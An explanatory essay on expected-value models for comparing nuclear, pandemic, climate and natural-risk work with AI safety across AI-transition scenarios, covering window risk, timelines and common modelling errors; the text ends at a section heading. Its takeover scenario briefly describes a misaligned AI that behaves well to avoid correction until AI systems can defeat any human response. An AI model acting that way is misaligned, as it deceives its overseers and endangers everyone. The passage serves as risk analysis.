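# Expected-Value Models of Nuclear, Pandemic, Climate and Natural Risk Work Across AI Outcomes

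## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Cause prioritisation means comparing very different problems by how much good extra money or work on each would do. The comparison gets harder when one problem might change the value of solving the others, as artificial intelligence may. A foundation with a fixed sum to give away could fund pandemic preparedness, work that makes nuclear war less likely, or AI safety, meaning research and policy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. If AI is going to remake the world within years or decades, the foundation has to ask how much preventing a war or pandemic will be worth after that change.

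One common answer is "almost nothing", because money spent on anything except AI looks wasted whether AI goes badly or well. If AI goes badly and leaves everyone dead or powerless, a vaccine stockpile only gives people a few more years, and an arms treaty only preserves a civilisation that is about to end anyway. If AI goes well, systems far more capable than any human expert will design the vaccines and help settle the conflicts better than today's grantees could.

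Both halves start from claims that people in the field make. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI as a possible solution to currently intractable global problems and as a possible cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that AI far beyond human ability could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons, if it did what people wanted.

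The argument leaves out the period before the AI transition. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could stop humanity from reaching the transition, in which case neither half of the argument would apply. Preventing such a catastrophe therefore keeps some value, which depends on how long the period lasts, how dangerous each year of it is, and how good the future after the transition would be. AI may also make this period more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, including the development of new weapons of mass destruction. Forethought, the research group that published it, adds that some of these challenges will arrive before any aligned superintelligence is available to handle them.

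Rejecting the two-sided argument does not settle where the money should go. Pandemic work could keep most of its value and still do less good per dollar than AI safety work. To find out, a funder needs rough estimates of all these quantities, which is the reason for building models.

The choice is a practical one in late 2026. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) has gone in ten years from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. The evidence listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), an episode recorded in July, includes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

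### Existential catastrophe, extinction and recovery

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nick Bostrom brought the idea into use in 2002, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compares the two definitions, recommends saying "extinction" when one means extinction, because "existential catastrophe" also covers other outcomes.

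Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe, for example if an engineered virus kills everyone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) also describes cases in which humanity survives but keeps only a small part of the future it might have had. After an all-out nuclear war, the survivors might live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation might never re-emerge. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

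Greaves also argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not in itself what we should fear. The loss might be small if humans evolved into something else, or if AIs with a comparable capacity for well-being replaced them. This matters for AI takeover, because whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the AIs do with the future.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* stresses that a catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. A war that killed half the world's population and set industry back three hundred years would therefore not count if humanity later recovered. Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Using the second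 figure in a model that needs the first would overstate the risk fiftyfold. The mistake is easy to make, and Convergence Analysis complains that writers often treat existential risks and global catastrophic risks as interchangeable.

Survivors of a collapse could not tell whether their descendants would rebuild, and Greaves notes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it would last. Modellers handle this uncertainty by giving each kind of disaster a probability of being permanent, which is usually a guess. That probability doesn't capture every lasting effect, because a war that civilisation recovers from might still change which countries build advanced AI, and how carefully. The simplest models leave this effect out.

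### Expected value, marginal value and yearly risk

The expected value of an uncertain outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The same calculation lets a funder compare a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe with a modest but near-certain benefit. This is the standard way to evaluate choices under uncertainty, but some people reject it for long shots, where the spending will most likely change nothing.

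The probability of a global catastrophe, unlike the odds of a lottery, has to be estimated. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold for such a catastrophe at five billion deaths and point out that no event has ever killed that many people, so there are no past frequencies to use. They rely on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation, technological trends and, above all, other people's published estimates. An expected value calculated from these probabilities carries all their uncertainty, however exact the final figure looks.

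A funder deciding today cares about marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average good done by all the dollars so far. For example, Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve this century's chance of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. A second system at the same price that halved the remaining risk would remove only half as much risk as the first.

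Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the usual case for spending on existential risk rests on cost-effectiveness at or near current levels of spending, and does not address how fast the returns would fall if far more money arrived. So a model could rank AI safety first for the next $10 million and have no bearing on the next $10 billion. How crowded each field already is matters for the same reason. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than on other world problems, which is some reason to expect good opportunities to remain.

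Yearly risk is the probability that a given thing happens in a given year. Shulman and Thornley report one estimate, aggregated from expert and forecaster opinion, of a 0.38% yearly risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The hazard rate is the yearly probability of an *existential* catastrophe from non-AI risks: nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nuclear war's contribution to the hazard rate must be much lower than 0.38%, since most such wars would probably leave survivors able to rebuild.

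Models need a yearly risk figure because nobody knows how many years to count before AI transforms the world. Published estimates usually cover a century, which is too long if the transformation comes in fifteen years. Climate risk is hard to express per year because the worst effects could come long after the emissions that made them unavoidable. Ord dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, regardless of when the damage appears.

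### The AI transition and three ways it could go

The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of what humans do and changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which used "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects on the world, so it does not require AI that thinks like a person.

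Readers kept underestimating the scale of change meant by "transformative AI". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. AI would qualify if it ran most laboratories, factories and offices within a decade, but not if it only made every office worker somewhat faster, as spreadsheets did.

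Three scenarios cover most of the ground.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals humans did not intend gain lasting control. Shulman and Thornley sketch how this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding its outputs, and the system can learn a goal that earns the reward in training but isn't the one they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system might realize that its developers would correct it if they noticed, and so behave well until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

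In the aligned superintelligence scenario, AI far more capable than humans exists and does what its overseers intend. Bostrom's picture of it includes cures for all diseases and help in keeping the peace. The definition doesn't require the overseers to be decent people. 80,000 Hours also worries about a dangerous group using AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. Such a group might have AI that obeyed it perfectly. Giving this scenario the highest possible value in a model means assuming that such a case won't happen or is rare.

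In the delay scenario, or "muddling through", the transition comes decades late, only partly, or not at all. For example, in 2070 AI might do much of the world's clerical work while human governments still run the armies and own thousands of nuclear warheads. The two-sided argument leaves out this scenario. Nuclear war and pandemics would threaten humanity for as long as they would have without the transition, and nothing would take over the work of preventing them.

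### Where the value lies, and for whom

Most models of this kind are longtermist, meaning they give a life a thousand years from now the same weight as a life today. Future lives then dominate the total because there could be so many of them. Greaves and Tarsney take a typical lower-end estimate of 10^16 future lives and conclude that the next century contains about 0.000001% of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. That figure looks a hundred times too small, because it implies only a hundred million lives in that century, while Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births in this one. Even with this correction, nearly all the value in the model comes after the transition if the transition happens within decades.

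The transition also matters because its results may last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole. Control by AI systems could be another, since software can be copied and need not die of old age. A model built on these assumptions counts the people a pandemic would kill in 2031, but they add very little to the total. Nearly all the value of pandemic prevention comes from raising the chance that humanity reaches the transition, so prevention loses nearly all its value in any scenario where the future after the transition is worthless.

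Some longtermists also adopt the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Without such a fall, a civilisation saved this decade would probably perish before it had lived through much of its long future. Greaves and Tarsney trace the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan and note that the hypothesis is disputed.

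For someone who counts only people alive today, a war that kills five billion people is nearly as bad as extinction, whether or not civilisation later recovers. The distinction between catastrophe and extinction therefore matters much less than it does to longtermists. Years of life before the AI transition also count in full. Preventing a pandemic five years before a misaligned takeover gives billions of people five more years of life, a benefit that is negligible in a longtermist model. Shulman and Thornley argue from present people's interests alone that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They estimate that an American alive now has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that risk comes from AI, so the estimate supports work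 on AI safety at least as strongly as work on nuclear war and pandemics.

Counting only people alive today also changes the assessment of AI itself, because they would miss its benefits if it came late. Bostrom takes this view and supposes that superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above roughly 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and never launching is an extreme alternative. But on assumptions like these, people alive today have a very large personal stake in surviving until the transition, and so in avoiding a nuclear war before then.

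## Setting up the calculation

The simplest case has one scenario. Suppose that the AI transition will come in T years, and that the hazard rate before it is h. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 - h. If the yearly risk stays the same, and getting through one year doesn't change the odds in the next, humanity gets through all T years with probability (1 - h)^T. The window risk, R, is the chance that it doesn't:

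R = 1 - (1 - h)^T

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same formula, with centuries in place of years, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). When the risk is small and the window short, R is close to h times T. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a window risk of 0.996% over ten years, compared with 1% by multiplication. Over a century, the figures are 9.5% and 10%. Multiplication gives a higher figure because it also counts catastrophes that would strike after an earlier one had ended everything.

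The scenario value, v, is the value of the future if humanity survives the window, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for aligned superintelligence. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar scale, but sets 1 as the best feasible future. It multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future given survival. Doing the same here gives (1 - R) × v, which is R × v less than the future would be worth without non-AI risk.

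### The value of cutting non-AI risk

A programme that lowers the window risk by a fraction r, from R to (1 - r) × R, gives back r × R × v. Since nobody knows which scenario will happen, the modeller weights each one by its probability p and adds up the results:

Value of the programme ≈ r × (sum over scenarios of p × R × v) + near-term lives saved

The formula needs r to be a proportional cut in risk. Thorstad warns that "a 20% reduction in risk" can mean a proportional fall, from 10% to 8%, or a fall of 20 percentage points, from 30% to 10%. A 1% proportional cut takes a 4% risk to 3.96%, while a cut of one percentage point takes it to 3%, a reduction 25 times as large.

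An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. The yearly risk is 0.1% in all three scenarios.

| Scenario | p | T (years) | v | R | p × R × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.996% | 0.00498 |
| Misaligned takeover | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.996% | 0 |
| Delay | 0.3 | 40 | 0.5 | 3.923% | 0.00588 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.01086 |

A programme that cuts non-AI risk by 1% is therefore worth about 0.000109, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the value of an aligned future. The delay scenario contributes 54% of that, although it is less likely than alignment and half as valuable, because a 40-year window has almost four times the risk of a ten-year one. The takeover scenario contributes nothing. Non-AI risks lower the expected value of the future from 0.65 to about 0.639, so removing them all would add only about 0.011.

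The formula is approximate because a real programme lowers the yearly risk, h, and a 1% cut in h lowers R by slightly less than 1%. This is because some of the worlds that escape a catastrophe in year five will suffer one in year thirty. The exact result is 0.000107, so the approximation makes little difference at these levels of risk.

How long the cut lasts matters more. The example assumes that it lasts for the whole window, which is easier to believe for a ten-year window than a 40-year one, since treaties can lapse and stockpiles can expire. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a yearly model of existential risk with this duration, which it calls persistence, as a separate input, and found that persistence plays a key role in the estimates. If the programme's effect faded after ten years in every scenario, its value in the example would fall by about 40%, to 0.000064, and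 all of the loss would come from the delay scenario.

The near-term lives saved need a separate calculation. Suppose each catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. The chance of a catastrophe across the three scenarios is 1.87%, so a 1% relative reduction in that chance saves about 1.5 million lives in expectation. This figure includes people in takeover worlds and leaves out smaller disasters, which most of these programmes would also help to prevent.

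Adding these 1.5 million near-term lives to the long-run term requires an estimate of how many lives the future holds. If an aligned future holds 10^16 lives, the lower-end estimate that Greaves and Tarsney use, then 0.000109 of it is about a trillion lives, and the 1.5 million are negligible in comparison. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. With 30 billion future lives, the long-run term shrinks to about 3.3 million, only about twice the near-term one. The projection extends present trends, so it is a poor guide to a world with superintelligence, but it does show that whether the near-term term can be dropped depends on the assumed population size. The long-run term alone doesn't depend on that size, because every v is relative to the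 aligned future.

### The matching line for AI safety

AI safety work, in this model, moves probability from the takeover scenario to the aligned one. Call the amount moved q. In a share q of possible worlds the future is now worth (1 - R) × v(aligned) where it would have been worth (1 - R) × v(takeover). The gain is the difference:

Value of AI safety work = q × (1 - R) × (v(aligned) - v(takeover))

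This version requires the same window in both scenarios. If the windows differ, each v must be multiplied by its own survival chance. In the example, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.990 × 1, or 0.0099, though this may be far harder to achieve than a 1% proportional cut in another risk.

The calculation includes the factor (1 - R) because an aligned AI project does no good in a world that an engineered pandemic has already ended. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) explain in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that the chances of surviving separate risks multiply. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%) and the second gives 3.2% (4% × 80%). In their study, 783 people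 split an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival, which is a reason to write the multiplication down even in a model this small.

Multiplication also means that each kind of work makes the other more valuable. AI safety work is worth more if humanity is likely to reach the transition, and pandemic work is worth more if the transition is likely to go well. In the example, non-AI risks reduce the value of AI safety work by about 1%, while the chance of takeover reduces the value of pandemic work by 20%.

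Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) values takeover prevention in much the same way, as the fall in takeover risk times the expected value of a future without takeover. That value depends partly on the chance of avoiding other catastrophes over roughly the next century. The paper's co-authors, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, put this chance at 97% to 98.5% if AI research is fully automated by 2027 and at 95% to 95.5% if that happens by 2045. MacAskill says the term has little effect on the total.

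### What the inputs stand for, and where they come from

We can estimate only part of h from data, mainly the risk from natural hazards, for which humanity's own record is a guide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which separates background extinction risk from the risk of misaligned AI, notes that with natural risks alone humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years. That implies a yearly risk of a few in a million at most. The 0.1% yearly risk in the example would give an expected lifespan of only a thousand years, so almost all of that 0.1% has to come from risks that humans create.

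Extinction-level biological catastrophes have no comparable historical record. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate how many to expect per century, and Thorstad reproduces their results. The estimates range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100, a more than ten-thousandfold difference. Someone who starts from data still has to choose a method, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the model.

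The scenario probabilities are opinion. Evidence such as alignment test results bears on them, but no formula turns that evidence into a 20% chance of takeover, and informed people disagree widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his own figures are there to show "the right order of magnitude". The window T is only partly opinion, since trends in computing power and AI performance inform it but don't settle it.

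The values are the hardest to check, because v combines a forecast with a moral judgement. MacAskill and Taylor use the same framework, but they value a future without takeover, with AI research automated by 2035, at 0.068 and 0.27 of a near-best one. Most of that fourfold gap comes from their estimates of the chance that the people who end up with power will have good enough values, which MacAskill puts at 19.5% and Taylor at 65%. Taylor describes several of these inputs as "illegible guesses". The value v must also account for everything that happens after the transition, including later catastrophes, so anyone who rejects the time of perils hypothesis should enter a lower value for the aligned future in absolute terms, which makes the near-term lives count for more.

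The remaining term, r, has to be guessed. Trials can measure whether an air filter removes viruses, but not what percentage of existential risk that removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would buy a 1% proportional cut in biological risk. The 1% in the example has no cost attached, so the 0.000109 measures benefit but not yet benefit per dollar.

### Fixing the scenario probabilities first

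The probabilities p describe how AI would turn out if no non-AI catastrophe happened first. They have to be set before the programme enters the calculation, because the programme changes the probabilities of what will actually happen. In the example, those actual probabilities are 49.5% for an aligned future, 19.8% for takeover, 28.8% for delay and 1.9% for a non-AI catastrophe, and a 1% cut in non-AI risk shifts all four. A modeller who used them as the p's would count non-AI risk twice, because they already include it and multiplying by 1 - R would apply it again.

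Asking a forecaster "assuming no nuclear war happens first, when will AGI arrive?" can produce a misleadingly early date. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* gives the example of a forecaster called Alice, who would put the median date for AGI 50 years away if she ignored the possibility of collapse. Given that no nuclear war happens first, her median is only 33 years, because the worlds in which AGI arrives before a war are disproportionately those where it comes early. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, a nuclear war risk of about 0.7% a year is enough to produce this shift.

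Conditioning on survival also lowers the probability of the delay scenario. In the example the drop is trivial, from 30% to 29.4%, but with a yearly risk of 1% the probability would fall to 24%. Since delay supplies more than half of the programme's value, asking the question the natural way, conditional on survival, makes non-AI work look worse than it is, and the error grows with the level of risk. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* suggests instead imagining a future drawn at random. If that future ends in nuclear war, one draws again from the worlds that had reached the date of the war with neither AGI nor a catastrophe, and uses the date of AGI in the new draw.

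### Multiplying average risk by the best future

A common shortcut multiplies the overall chance of a non-AI catastrophe before the transition by the value of a future that goes well. In the example, the overall chance is 1.87%. Multiplying it by 1 for an aligned future and by the 1% cut gives 0.000187, which is over 70% too high. This is because the shortcut counts the programme as saving an aligned future in the worlds where AI takes over, and a future of full value in the delayed worlds, where the future is worth half.

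The mistake is easy to see in the survival multiplier, the expected value of the future preserved when a non-AI catastrophe is avoided. The multiplier is the sum of p × R × v divided by the sum of p × R, which is 0.58 in the example. In the faulty version it is exactly 1, which is inconsistent with assigning a 20% chance to takeover.

Using the average value of the future, 0.65, gives a better estimate, but it is still 12% too high because the catastrophes fall mostly in the delay scenario, where the future is worth less. The error can be far larger when the riskiest worlds also have the worst futures. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives an example in which a badly run world has a 38% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 1%, while a well-run world has a 2% risk and a future worth 19%. In that example, multiplying the average risk by the average value of the future overstates the value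 of preventing catastrophe about fivefold.

In a published estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied biological risk by 10^16 life-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion for a million years. Thorstad objects that other risks could end that future much sooner. If total existential risk is 20% per century, the expected future lasts about four centuries, and the cost per life-year under one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods rises from $18-50 to $7,100-20,000. If the programme lowers risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000-100,000. Thorstad's benchmark, taken from global health charities, is roughly $100.

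These corrections assume a 20% risk in every century forever. In Thorstad's own figures, the cost of a lasting cut in risk returns to $18-50 if the risk is 1% per century, so anyone who expects risk to fall after the transition can keep much of the original estimate. Thorstad's point that risk and the size of the future must be modelled together still holds, because riskier futures contain fewer lives. The calculation does this by putting p, R and v in one sum.

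### Counting takeover twice

Headline figures for existential risk, such as Ord's estimate of about one in six for the next hundred years, usually cover every cause, including AI. A modeller who converts such a figure into a yearly risk and uses it as h counts AI takeover twice, once in the window risk and once in its own row.

In the example, a 20% chance of takeover over ten years is about 2.2% a year. Adding this to the 0.1% annual risk raises the window risk to 21% over ten years and 61% over forty. The 1% programme then appears to be worth 0.00195, or 18 times the correct figure, because the calculation includes takeover risk in the risk that a vaccine stockpile reduces. The same mistake lowers the estimated value of AI safety work by a fifth, through the factor 1 - R. Both errors favour non-AI work. A window risk in the tens of percent over a few decades is the sign of this mistake.

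Avoiding the error requires deciding where some mixed cases belong. In *Ajeya's quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra puts existential risk at about 20-30% from AI and 1-3% from biology, taking the biological figure from a colleague. When a reader asked whether that figure included catastrophes involving AI, Cotra guessed that it covers people who use AI tools to make worse bioweapons, but not misaligned AIs that use bioweapons to take over. This division is sensible because someone releasing an AI-designed virus in 2029 would end the window early, just as a natural pandemic would. The figure also already accounts for the colleague's short timelines, so it is closer to a risk over the window than a risk per century, and dividing it by a hundred to get h would make the yearly risk too low.

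Drawing the line there leaves out some of the value of biodefence. Cotra points out that better biodefences would also help against an AI that tried to take over with a bioweapon, so comparing the two percentages somewhat favours AI. To credit the programme for this without double counting, the modeller can estimate how much the defences reduce the probability of takeover and value that reduction with the AI safety line, as a separate entry.

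## Choosing how many years the other risks have to strike

Shorter AI timelines lower the value of work on other risks because there are fewer years in which nuclear war, pandemics or other risks could end humanity before the AI transition. Will Aldred gives an example using nuclear risk. If the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5%, the chance of a conflict before the transition is 22% when the transition is 50 years away and 7% when it is 15 years away. Aldred adds that the same reasoning applies to asteroids and engineered pandemics, so shorter timelines make AI risk more important and everything else less important.

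The 22% and 7% are the risks of any nuclear conflict, existential or not. If one in fifty conflicts would be existential, as Ord's estimates imply, the existential risk is 0.5% over the longer window and 0.15% over the shorter one. The shorter timeline then removes 70% of the risk that prevention could address, slightly more than in Aldred's version.

Aldred uses the formula for R and assumes that the risk stops counting at the transition, because life afterwards will be a "different ball game".

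### Effects that outlast the transition

Michael Aird agrees with the rest of the argument but is less sure of that assumption. Aird thinks it at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true, and wants funders to account for the remaining chance when they set priorities. In a 2021 comment, Aird compares the AI transition with the industrial revolution. Many countries, religions and political systems survived the industrial revolution by decades or centuries. People who campaigned beforehand for democracy or the abolition of slavery made the later world better, probably in ways they could have predicted, and not only by changing how industrialisation went. Similarly, work that improves government decisions or lowers the risk of war today might still do some good after a transition in the 2050s.

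Aird's examples are campaigns that succeeded, and a funder can't tell in advance which campaigns will. The industrial revolution also took generations, so old institutions had time to adapt. Some forecasters now expect AI to cause as much change within a few years.

The objection can enter the model in two places. If the programme still lowers the risk of war for some years after the transition, the window should include those years. In the three-scenario example, adding ten years to the aligned scenario's window raises the value of the 1% cut by 45%, from 0.000109 to 0.000158. If the programme instead makes the world after the transition better, it raises the scenario value v, and the gain is p × (1 - R) × the increase in v. Raising v from 1 to 1.0001 in the aligned scenario would add about 0.00005, nearly half the programme's value from preventing catastrophe. Nobody could measure an effect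 that small, so a modeller who includes the term can reach almost any conclusion. Aird gives a good reason to run the model both with and without the term, but no reason to favour a particular number.

### What the forecasts date

Choosing T means using someone's forecast, and forecasters predict the dates of different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses several milestones. One is the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, which would lead a company that had it to prefer a staff made up only of AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The broadest is "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than top human experts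 at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In their newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35-65%. Their biggest single piece of evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

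The forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August his median was November 2027. A pandemic programme that runs for several years can't change its plans every quarter, so its funder needs a T that allows for further shifts in either direction.

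Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the METR evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because that step may need data that is slow to gather in other fields. Tadepalli also doubts the acceleration itself. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and Tadepalli suspects its staff would deny that preference. Survey answers from OpenAI researchers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, but the survey asked what they would give up to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The doubt about the later step matters more for choosing T, because it applies even if the forecast for 2027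 is exactly right.

None of these milestones ends nuclear risk, because the United States and Russia will still have their warheads when a company stops needing human programmers. The window closes when the AI transition has changed the world enough for the old risks to stop mattering, for better or worse, and a modeller has to add the years between the milestone and that point. Even the gap between two AI milestones is uncertain. To forecast the time from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead capped each simulated gap at a limit drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Governments and factories would need more time to put such an AI to use.

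The group's forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or deliberate slowdown, but a funder needs to know when the transition will actually happen. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A 20% chance of a ten-year pause would add two years to the expected time before the transition, so slowing AI down would make work on nuclear war and pandemics more valuable.

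### Why the median misleads

Forecasters usually publish a median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the transition a 55% chance of coming in 5 years, a 25% chance in 15 and a 20% chance in 60. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the window risk is as follows.

| T (years) | p | p × T | R | p × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.50% | 0.27% |
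| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.49% | 0.37% |
| 60 | 0.20 | 12 | 5.83% | 1.17% |
| Total | 1 | 18.5 | | 1.81% |

The median window is 5 years and the mean is 18.5. The 60-year case, which the forecaster thinks unlikely, contributes 12 of those 18.5 years. Entering the mean gives a window risk of 1.83%, which is almost exactly right, while entering the median gives 0.50%, less than a third of the right figure.

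The mean works when the risk is small because R is then close to h × T. At a yearly risk of 1% it starts to fail, giving 17.0% instead of the correct 15.3%. It can't be used at all for a forecaster who thinks the transition might never come, because the mean is then infinite. Calculating R for each date and averaging the results avoids both problems. It also allows a different v for each date, which matters if a late transition leads to a different future from an early one.

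Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are just over two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. In August, Lifland's median was about three and a half years away, and the slowest tenth of the distribution started 44 years away. That tenth adds at least 4.4 years to the mean wait, more than the wait until the median. All three have since moved their dates earlier, and they may also have shortened their tails. But a 35-65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 leaves at least 35% for all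 later dates combined, and the expected window depends on how they spread that probability.

The tail is also the part of a forecast that depends most on judgement. Halstead's model gave a nearly 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered it to 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of a later date. The AI Futures Project told a reader that signs of slower progress could make the team less certain and spread its probability over more years. One reason it gave was that computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly further into the future.

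Using the most likely year is even worse. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who took T from the title therefore used a value below the median, which was probably itself well below the mean.

In the three-scenario example, very short timelines cut T from ten years to two in the aligned and takeover scenarios but leave it at forty in the delay scenario. This reduces the programme's value by 37%, to 0.000069. The delay scenario then supplies 85% of that value, so a funder who accepts the 2027 forecasts should examine the 30% chance of delay most closely.

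### Time a programme takes to work

Most programmes protect nobody at first. A new kind of vaccine needs trials and factories, and a treaty needs years of negotiation. Even in global health, where the methods are well tested, charities have to plan, hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much more money (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The useful window is T minus this lead time, or zero if the lead time is longer than T.

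A programme that takes five years to work is worth nothing in the 5-year case above. It has ten useful years in the 15-year case and 55 in the 60-year case, so its expected useful window is 13.5 years, and the 60-year case accounts for 81% of that. A modeller who used the median of five years would conclude that the programme was worthless. Subtracting the lead time from the mean gives the right answer only when no case is shorter than the lead time. That condition holds here, but with an eight-year lead time the subtraction gives 10.5 years instead of the correct 12.15. In the three-scenario example, a five-year lead time lowers the programme's value by 30%, to 0.000076.

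A slow programme also loses less from a late start. If the funder waited five years to see whether the transition came before starting the same five-year programme, the expected useful window would fall from 13.5 years to 11.25, or by 17%. For a programme that works at once, the same wait would shorten the window by 27%. This favours spending early money on whatever takes effect quickly, such as protective equipment that factories already make, if it gives about as much protection for the money.

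All these figures depend on the protection lasting for the whole window. If a programme works at once but its effect fades after ten years, the expected years of protection fall from 18.5 to 7.25, and the 60-year case accounts for 28% of them instead of 65%. Adding a five-year lead time reduces the expected protection to 4.5 years. A funder can't use the possibility of a long window to justify a programme unless the programme would still be working decades from now.

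### Whether grantmakers have priced timelines in

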